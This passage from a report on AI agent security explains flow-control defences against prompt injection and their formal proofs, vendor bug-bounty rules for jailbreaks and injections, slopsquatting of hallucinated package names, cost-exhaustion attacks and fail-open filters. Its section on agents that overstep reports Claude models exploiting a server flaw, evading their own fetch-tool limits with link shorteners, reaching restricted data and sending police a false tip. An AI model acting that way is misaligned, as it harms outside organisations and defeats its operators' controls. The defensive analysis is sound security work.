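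Better models can't eliminate the whole drop in completed tasks, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is the pattern the policy is meant to block. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a similar drop when they reran CaMeL with newer models on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18. The margins of error exceed ±20 percentage points because there are only 16 different tasks.

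Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. It did so partly through endorsement, in which the planner declares, before seeing any outside text, that a particular piece of untrusted data may be treated as trusted. When they removed endorsement in tests with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the score fell from 36 to 30. Endorsement also allowed the only successful attacks, 2 in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Flow control could have stopped these attacks only by blocking any payment directed by the file, including the legitimate one.

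Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons overstate how much flow control hinders an agent. The comparisons count a blocked action as a failed task, but in practice the software can ask a person to approve it. They also let the undefended agent act without supervision, while real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to confirm consequential actions. An agent with flow control needs fewer approvals than an undefended agent supervised in this way, because it has to ask only about actions that its policy would block. A basic version cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent whose planner has access to the labels and policies, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs.

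If the courier emails a list of ten parcels to refund, the supervisor can endorse the whole email once or approve each refund separately. Endorsing the email is quicker, but any injected instruction she overlooks then counts as hers. Costa and colleagues warn that people who face many approval prompts grow tired of them.

### What the proofs cover

Some researchers want machine-checked proofs because a design can look sound and still leak data. Costa and colleagues prove by hand that label tracking of the kind FIDES uses gives explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data does not affect what is sent to public places. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of sequence. For example, if an assistant sends a certain email only during a fraud investigation, sending it reveals the investigation even if the text is harmless.

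CaMeL tracks some of these indirect flows, but Garby and colleagues found one that it misses. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret condition fails. The interpreter labels the flag secret if the change happens but otherwise leaves it public, even though "yes" then reveals that the condition held. They found a second leak outside the interpreter, in ordinary software that starts a new attempt whenever the policy blocks one. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

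The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, establishes that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Noninterference requires that secrets not affect what an outsider sees, and this version adapts it to a random model and to runs that may never finish.

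In simplified notation, the theorem is:

If (C₀, e₀) ~ₘ (C₁, e₁), then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

Here C is the conversation so far, e is the program, and m is the level of data that an observer may see. The sign ~ₘ means that two starting points differ only in data above that level. The double brackets stand for the probabilities of everything the observer might see at the end. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs stop at a policy check or never finish. The sign ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, which is the case if the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, summed over all outcomes, is at most 1.

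Suppose the secret is whether the fraud team is investigating a customer, and the customer sees either a delivery date or a request to phone. Without an investigation, 60 percent of runs show the date, 30 percent show the request, and 10 percent stop early. With one, the figures are 50, 40 and 10 percent. The theorem allows this difference because the larger probabilities for each output, 60 and 40 percent, add up to no more than 100 percent. If the probabilities were 90 and 10 percent in one case and 10 and 90 in the other, the larger values would add up to 180 percent, so no program in the language can behave that way. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average chance of not finishing, here 10 percent. An operator can therefore limit leakage by keeping blocked runs rare and restricting automatic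 retries.

The theorem holds even for agents that write and run their own code. A companion theorem shows that endorsing data, meaning declaring it trustworthy, removes protection against bad instructions in that data but cannot expose secrets.

Noninterference is too strict for an agent whose job includes telling outsiders private facts. If the retailer's assistant emails a delivery date to anyone who quotes a valid order number, what the outsider sees depends on private data, by design. Dongol proposes relative security for this case. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same runtime monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. For any two possible values of the secret, s₁ and s₂:

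If an attacker can tell s₁ from s₂ through the real agent, then an attacker can also tell them apart through the reference agent.

An injected message that obtains the delivery date passes this test, because an honest request would have obtained it too. One that also obtains the customer's home address fails, because the reference agent never sends addresses. The operator doesn't need a separate list of what the agent may disclose, since the plan already determines it.

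Dongol checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. The main result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor uses a fence, which permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call at the moment the agent first reads untrusted text. If the monitor withdraws the tools any later, an injected call can run first. A fence would take away the supervisor's assistant's email tool before it could write to Dana, so fences suit tasks that end with reading. Dongol also finds that a person should approve the exact message, because if the supervisor approves only the use of email, an injected call can use up her approval before the planned message is sent.

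Relative security covers only leaks, so an injection that made the assistant pay an undeserved refund without revealing anything would not violate it. It applies to agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted text, not to those whose model chooses each step as it goes. The fence theorem also assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that when the model follows injections doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. The definition compares what attackers could distinguish using all possible messages, not how much they learn from one message. If the planned agent confirms whether a guessed PIN is correct, an injection that reveals the whole PIN is still relatively secure, because an attacker could already tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them.

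### What the guarantees assume

All of these proofs are about a description of the system, as with the payment gate, and an operator has to make the actual system match that description.

The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system could also upgrade a document to "trusted" after a classifier finds no injection in it, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the classifier.

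Labelling is especially difficult for a public assistant. Costa and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks come from documents and websites, but the retailer's customer may be the attacker. If the software labels customers' messages as trusted, flow control does not stop a direct injection, but if it labels them as untrusted, a strict policy blocks every refund that a customer requests. For the public assistant, the retailer therefore has to rely on the payment gate and the login. It can still use flow control for internal assistants and for files that customers upload.

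The policy must also be correct and cover every route by which data can leave. Someone has to write rules for each tool, which Qu and colleagues consider impractical when an agent can use many third-party tools.

The guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL depend on tools behaving as described, but some agent frameworks let users install components from strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 such components, in which 26.1 percent had at least one security vulnerability. They also cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious components in the public catalogue of the agent framework OpenClaw. A malicious email tool could send a copy of every message to the tool's author after the message had passed the label check.

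Finally, attackers must not be able to learn secrets through side channels, such as the timing of replies or the size of network packets. Costa and colleagues exclude side channels from their model. Dongol shows that even a refusal can be a side channel, because an error message that names the tool the monitor blocked may reveal a private setting to an attacker. Exact-message approval is secure against someone who sees only the contents and order of messages, but it can leak a little information to someone who also sees when they arrive.

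### A bound on what training reveals

Flow control governs the data an agent handles while it works, but a model can also reveal data from its training. Suppose the retailer wants to train a model further on old support conversations. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much the trained model can reveal about any single record.

Let A be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

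Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, if a result has a 1 in 1,000 chance when a certain conversation is left out of the training data, it has at most about a 2.7 in 1,000 chance when the conversation is included. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting each record's effect on every training step and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

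The bound covers the trained model itself, so it holds however many questions an attacker asks. This makes it much stronger than a filter that catches most leaks. But the bound applies to each record separately. If a customer appears in 20 conversations and each counts as a record, the factor for all her records together grows from e^ε to e^(20ε). The bound also doesn't cover an order record that the software pastes into the prompt. The retailer needs access control to protect that.

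### A false answer can pass every check

None of these guarantees would have stopped the assistant from inventing its 60-day refund rule. The returns policy on the server was trusted and public, the customer was entitled to a reply, and the reply revealed no secrets. In its standard form, FIDES checks labels before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, so it wouldn't have examined the sentence stating the rule.

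An attacker can also exploit this gap. Costa and colleagues note that an injected passage can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Dana would then receive an email that has correct labels but doesn't mention the courier.

Qu and colleagues name four properties that an agent would need to carry out its user's intent under attack. Instruction integrity means every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Data flow integrity means data goes only where its source permits. Tool integrity means each tool does what it is declared to do and nothing else. Judgment integrity means irrelevant text from an attacker doesn't change the agent's decisions, such as how it ranks products or scores a paper.

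In a May 2026 review of eleven defences, Qu and colleagues found that none fully covered all four of instructions, data flow, judgment and tools. They credit CaMeL with full coverage of instructions and data flow but none of judgment or tools. The defences built for OpenClaw partially cover tools. Qu and colleagues based these ratings on reading each design and ran no new tests. Their rating for CaMeL's data flow looks generous, because "full" is supposed to mean provable and CaMeL has no such proof. Garby and colleagues also found leaks in it.

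Judgment integrity is the hardest of the four to enforce, because the agent has to read the untrusted text to judge it. Qu and colleagues define it as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the decision, q the user's request, d the material under review and δ any irrelevant text that an attacker adds to it. (This δ is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) A decision can satisfy this equation and still be wrong, as when an assistant wrongly tells every customer they have 60 days to return worn shoes, regardless of any text added to the conversation.

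## When is a wrong answer or an outage a security problem?

An attacker who plants a document can make the retailer's assistant state a false refund rule, but the assistant can also invent the same rule with no attacker involved. Companies handle these cases differently. A security problem goes to an on-call team, may earn its finder a reward and may enter a public catalogue, while a wrong answer usually goes to a feedback form. AI companies therefore have to distinguish the two, and many have published how they do it.

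### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outside researchers can report a weakness and which weaknesses the company wants to hear about. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, and only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI issues. In those 48 policies, they counted 140 mentions of particular issues and recorded whether the vendor accepted or excluded each one.

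| Issue | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The study's introduction gives 17 percent for hallucination, which matches one acceptance divided by the six exclusions rather than by all seven mentions. With either divisor, the figure depends on a single vendor.

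The percentages also leave out vendors whose policies don't mention AI, some of which accept AI reports anyway. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run any code through its agent. The ranking in the table is more informative than the exact numbers. Vendors nearly always accept a finding described by the security goal it breaches, and less often accept one described by a technique or by bad content.

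Piao and colleagues also collected the vendors' reasons for excluding issues. Eight vendors wanted evidence of a real security impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected of a language model. Five objected that researchers could not reproduce the results consistently. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The criteria Google published in 2023 depended on who was affected. Google excluded false or forbidden content, such as hallucinations, that users produce in their own sessions. It accepted prompt injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes a later scheme in which Google excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks as categories but still paid for attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive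 data. A prompt injection that does either can therefore still qualify.

Microsoft similarly rates a prompt injection critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to important. Microsoft assesses content problems separately and gives them no severity rating. Its content categories include false information "created with the intent to deceive", so an unintentional hallucination doesn't clearly fit there either.

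OpenAI's policy for cataloguing vulnerabilities covers threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty for harms that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Under this bounty, it accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

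The 50 percent threshold helps OpenAI's staff, who have to reproduce every report, but it is a poor measure of risk. A hostile email that hijacks an agent one time in ten falls well short of the threshold, but an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users can expect about 100 successes.

Google's own-session test also suits a provider better than an operator. If a customer coaxes the retailer's assistant into promising a refund, the false promise appears only in that customer's session, but the retailer may have to honour it, as Air Canada did. An operator that copies a provider's scope rules into its incident process would have no category for that loss.

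### Can a model have a vulnerability?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is the public catalogue of security flaws. Each entry has an identifier that companies can use to check whether they run the affected product and whether a fix exists. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that entries should almost never name a model. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA reasons that a model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is still doing what it was designed to do, which is compute an output from an input, so the weakness is in the application that gave strangers access to the model without adequate controls.

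NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the application passes them on. The database executes the commands correctly, so the repair belongs in the application. For any proposed entry about a model, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case, because all such models are susceptible to hostile prompts. Its one possible exception is a model that someone has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger sets off a chosen behaviour, since users can identify and replace that particular file.

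The people who run the catalogue tend to agree. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when AI problems should receive identifiers. The draft covers prompt injection and model files that can run hidden code when loaded. The working group that wrote it stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

The SQL comparison is imperfect. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, so application developers can only limit the damage, as the retailer does with its payment gate. NVIDIA's rule therefore assigns that work to people who can do it, but it leaves operators without a public record when a particular model version is unusually easy to hijack or prone to error.

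*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate system to fill that gap. It defines a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of the model's design, whether or not it breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability. The paper's main example is bias. An auditor might certify a model as unbiased, and someone might later find that it is unfair to a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group and the model's other users need to know, even though no attacker has gained anything.

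Under the proposal, developers would publish each model's intent and scope in an extended version of its model card, the standard document that describes a model's uses and limits. Researchers would report departures from the stated intent and scope, software would help reproduce them, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A developer could avoid reports by describing the scope very narrowly, so the proposal also allows common uses to be added to the scope.

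Cattell and colleagues don't want to record every wrong answer. Users expect a spam filter to misjudge some messages, and a report of one missed email, or even thousands, may only lead to an update of the training data. A report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is far more useful. But a developer may consider some outputs unacceptable even if they occur only once. The retailer's 60-day rule would be an ordinary error if it appeared in one conversation, but a strong candidate for a flaw if a common way of asking about shoes produced it nearly every time.

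There is some evidence that the gap matters. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors in their study to an incident database and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents, while only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably covers misinformation more than security bugs that are fixed quietly.

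### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. This hallucination is harmless on its own, because the installation fails with an error. But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker finds out which names a model tends to invent and uploads malicious code under one of them, the next programmer to follow the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

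Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They took half of their prompts from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, and had a language model write the rest from descriptions of widely used packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then compared the names with the packages listed on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 percent named packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

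An attacker needs to predict the false names, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the model repeated the same false name all ten times, and in 39 percent it never repeated it. Sampling tokens more conservatively didn't help, which suggests that the false name was often the model's most probable continuation.

Newer models still make this mistake. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of package mentions were invented names, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model did no worse than the others. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach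 customers of several providers. The models had no search tool, and an agent that looks packages up might do better.

Smaller models are still much worse at naming packages that exist. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them small, invented about 25 percent of the Python packages they named. Adding relevant package information to the prompt cut that share to about 12 percent.

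How often attackers exploit these names is less certain. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts an early experiment by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who registered a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, but the count doesn't show how many people were following a model's advice. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, and that at least one of the packages contained malware. The other registrations may be innocent, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

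The attack defeats an obvious safety check, which is to look up the package name. Before anyone registers the invented name, the lookup fails and a program can catch the error. Afterwards, the lookup succeeds and the malicious package passes. A list of packages that the retailer's own staff have reviewed works in both cases, because the invented name isn't on it.

In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the model's tendency to invent a certain name is a non-malicious vulnerability, and registering that name is the attack. The hallucination became a security problem because an outsider could predict it and could profit when someone acted on it. An invented web address or telephone number might meet the same two conditions. The 60-day rule meets them only if a customer can coax the assistant into repeating it.

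NVIDIA's position suits this case. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, part of a catalogue of weakness types that accompanies CVE, includes "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". A coding tool that installs any package its model names has that weakness, and the tool's developer can fix it even if the model still invents packages.

### Planted documents and insecure code

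Suppose the retailer's assistant searches the web for delivery information, and a fraudster publishes a page that gives a false number for the courier's refund line. The assistant repeats the number, and a customer calls it and reads out her card details. The harm to her is the same whether a fraudster planted the number or the model generated it by mistake.

The security triad doesn't fit this case neatly. The assistant disclosed nothing and stayed available. Integrity in the narrow sense is also intact, because the fraudster used his own page and altered no record belonging to the retailer or the courier. If he had broken into the retailer's server and changed the number there, the result for the customer would have been the same, but the attack would have been a plain breach of integrity.

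Company rules classify such cases by what the false text causes. Google accepted reports of attacks on training data only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. It also accepted reports of injections into tools whose responses are used in decisions that directly affect other users, but a page with a false number may contain no injected instruction. Microsoft lists an attacker's ability to manipulate generated output among the possible impacts of prompt injection, though below data theft and privileged actions. A planted lie that triggers a refund would therefore qualify much more easily than one that only persuades a reader, even if the reader loses more money. The retailer can't rely on a provider to handle lies that only persuade readers, but it can restrict answers about refunds to its own documents and the courier's official pages.

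Insecure generated code raises a different problem, because it may do everything the programmer asked. A coding assistant could have written the order lookup that matched customers by surname and postcode, and the code would have passed any test in which no two customers shared both. Whether it was a wrong answer depends on the specification. If the request said only "find the customer's order", the code was arguably correct, but it still exposed a stranger's address.

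Spracklen and colleagues cite an early test in which code-generating models introduced well-known types of weakness 40 percent of the time. Models have changed so much since then that the figure no longer applies to current ones. They also cite research in which programmers with AI assistance wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about its security.

Once the retailer puts the code into service, the weakness in it becomes an ordinary vulnerability in the retailer's own system. An attacker can exploit it regardless of who wrote the code, and the retailer fixes it by changing the code. The model's role in writing the code matters mainly for prevention, because the same prompt may have produced the same weakness in other programs.

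### Requests built to exhaust compute or budget

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable by using up a resource it needs. Language models are attractive targets because one short message can cause a lot of computation. Most providers charge by the token, so an attacker can also run up the operator's bill while the service keeps working.

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An ordinary conversation at the retailer uses 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens and costs about one cent, so 100,000 conversations a month cost $1,050. If an attacker pastes in 100,000 tokens of text and asks for a 20,000-token reply, that message costs the retailer 60 cents, and 1,750 such messages cost as much as the month's ordinary conversations.

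Agents can make this worse, because the software sends the model the conversation so far at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the total input after n steps is

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps use 55,000 input tokens and a hundred steps use about 5 million. A planted page that keeps an agent following links for ten times as many steps can therefore multiply the agent's cost by more than ninety. Providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but the total still grows faster than the number of steps.

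Vendors have said little about such attacks. Piao and colleagues found only two mentions of resource consumption, one accepting reports of it and one excluding them. Google's later bounty covers persistent denial of service. Cattell and colleagues classify DeepSloth, a 2020 denial-of-service attack on neural networks, as a traditional vulnerability, reasonably, because it threatens availability. An attack that only raises the bill is harder to classify, because every customer still gets an answer.

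The retailer can limit the length of messages and replies, the number of steps an agent may take, and how much it spends on each customer per day. It can also cap its total spending, but then an attacker with enough accounts can use up the budget and shut the assistant down for everyone. The retailer therefore has to choose between risking a financial loss and risking an outage.

The same limits help when nobody is attacking. A popular sale, or a bug that makes the retailer's software resend every failed request, can produce the same traffic as an attack.

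### A filter that lets everything through when it is down

Many operators run a separate safety filter that checks messages before they reach the model or checks replies before they reach customers. If the filter stops responding, the surrounding software must either block everything waiting to be checked, which engineers call failing closed, or let it all through unchecked, which they call failing open. Failing open keeps the service available to customers, so a team that measures itself on uptime has a reason to choose it.

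Suppose the retailer's filter fails open and is available 99.5 percent of the time, so it is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. An attack at a random moment has only a 0.5 percent chance of coming while the filter is down. But an attacker can send a forbidden request every minute and start the real attack when one gets through. If very long messages make the filter time out, the attacker doesn't have to wait at all. The availability figure then greatly overstates how often the filter protects against attacks.

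Google accepted reports of ways an attacker could reliably make a security control misclassify inputs. A filter that an attacker can disable seems at least as serious, although Google's rule covered misclassification, not outages.

Failing closed avoids the gap but adds 3.6 hours of downtime a month, and it lets anyone who can overload the filter stop the service. The retailer can choose a different setting for each task. While the filter is down, the assistant could keep giving opening hours from a fixed page but pass refund requests to staff. The payment gate should fail closed in any case, because a delayed refund is easier to fix than a fraudulent one.

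An outage that no attacker caused can still be a security failure, depending on what the component was protecting and how the rest of the system behaves without it.

### An agent that oversteps with no attacker present

Agents can also cause harm by doing something nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts several such cases involving its Claude models into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

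Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On a police page for tips about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

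Whether these cases are security problems depends on whose security is at stake. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is a security incident for the server's owner, whatever the motive. The same applies to obtaining data without the required token. Claude used link shorteners to evade one of Anthropic's controls, so that was a weakness in Anthropic's system even if no outsider lost anything. The false tip is different because the form was open to the public, so the model bypassed no access control, and a false statement submitted through the proper channel doesn't violate integrity in the narrow sense. It fits Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw much better than the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

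These faults are also hard to classify by intent, because nobody at Anthropic meant any harm. The causes were closer to an incomplete instruction and a tool that could do more than the task needed. But operators shouldn't treat such actions as random accidents. An agent that meets an obstacle may try several ways round it, and it can then behave more like an attacker than a faulty disk. Limits outside the model help whether or not anyone means harm. If the test software had blocked form submissions, the missing instruction would not have mattered.

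Anthropic considered the impact minimal and rated the October cases well below earlier ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often this would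 happen in a retailer's deployment.

The affected organisations may judge severity differently from the developer. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. People can report similar cases to OpenAI's safety bounty, which covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents even without an attacker, if the report shows plausible and material harm.

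### Sorting by cause and by consequence

These cases are disputed largely because some people classify them by cause, such as an attack, a programming mistake, a hallucination or a provider's outage, while others classify them by what someone lost. OpenAI classifies by cause when it excludes hallucinations from its vulnerability catalogue, while Microsoft classifies by consequence when it rates a prompt injection by the data or privileges at stake. The malicious package would be classified as a hallucination by cause, but as a compromised computer by consequence.

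Cause is the better guide for triage, which means deciding who should work on an incident. The table shows how the two methods would treat the hard cases at the retailer.

| Case | Who has to repair the cause | What the retailer or others can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package under an invented name | The team that runs the coding tool; the registry removes the package | Control of a computer and its data |
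| Planted refund number | The team that chooses the assistant's sources | Customers' money |
| Insecure generated code | The programmers who own the code | Customers' data |
| Requests that exhaust the budget | The team that sets limits on use | Money, or the service itself |
| Filter that fails open | The engineers who connected the filter | Whatever the filter protected |
| Agent that oversteps | The team that gave the agent its tools | Other organisations' data, time or trust |

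If the retailer reported all hallucinations to the model's provider, the report of the malicious package would go to a company that can't remove it from the registry or change the retailer's installation rules. Consequences still matter in triage because they determine urgency. Staff may not know for days whether an outage was an attack, but they know at once that customers can't get through, or that someone else's address is on the screen.

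It makes more sense for a risk assessment to start from consequences. A customer who loses $500 by calling a false telephone number loses the same amount whether a fraudster planted the number or the model invented it. An assessment that covers only attacks would leave out the invented number, and one divided between a security team and a quality team might count the loss twice or not at all.

To estimate how often the loss will occur, the retailer does need to know whether the cause is something a person can trigger at will. If the assistant invents a wrong number in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the retailer can expect about one case a month. If a fraudster's page comes up whenever customers ask about courier refunds, and 2,000 ask in a month, there could be 2,000 cases that month. Both causes belong under the same loss in the assessment, with a separate frequency estimate for each.

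## Why can no one guarantee that a model's answers are true?

The retailer's payment gate can check each refund against a paid order, but the retailer has no trusted record to check many of the assistant's sentences against. Three theoretical results about hallucination prove something narrower than the claim writers on AI often cite them for, that hallucination can never be eliminated. None of the three gives the error rate of a product on sale today.

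### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The resulting model is called a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting text well leads a base model to state falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Famous people account for 800 of them, with several mentions each, and the other 200 are about 200 people who each appear once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it concerns one of those 200 people, in which case the remaining 999 statements don't mention that person. So someone who has read 999 such statements should expect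 the next one to be about a new person roughly 20 percent of the time. This is the Good-Turing estimate from statistics, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new.

Now suppose people ask the model for birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. About 20 percent of the questions will concern people the text never mentions. The text always gives a date and never "I don't know", so a model that imitates it gives a date too. For the people the text never mentions, it can only guess, and it is right about one time in 365. It therefore gives a wrong date for about 19.9 percent of all questions.

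The model could avoid these errors by repeating only Einstein's birthday, but then it would no longer be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require that the statements it generates with a given probability make up about the same share of real text. Their bound holds for at least 99 percent of possible training texts:

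hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of documents. The bound is useful only if false versions vastly outnumber true ones, as with statements about who ate what for lunch, where and why. A birthday has only 364 false versions, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from an M of 0.2 leaves a negative number, so the bound is uninformative for birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) notes that another form of the bound also becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

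Kalai and colleagues later proved a version with smaller corrections. If the text contains a billion birthday statements and 20 percent of them appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18.9 percent of the time. With only 1,000 statements, the corrections exceed 100 percent, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the example above, which only illustrates the mechanism.

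Neither version implies that a model must get well-known facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in references to published articles, which usually appear in many places. Models have still invented references, perhaps because they have too little capacity to store every title. Russinovich and colleagues kept an invented reference in their article, with a note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made it up.

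*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship experimentally. The paper focused on the general direction of the relationship because its size varied considerably with the model and the data. An operator therefore can't calculate an error rate by counting rare facts, but the result helps identify risky questions. For example, a question about a small retailer's returns policy carries much the same risk as one about an obscure birthday if the policy appears on only one web page or has changed since the provider collected the training text.

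### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument from rare facts to errors in general, by comparing writing with an easier task. The easier task is to judge whether a given statement is valid. In the test they define, half the statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors chosen at random. Any base model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

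generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

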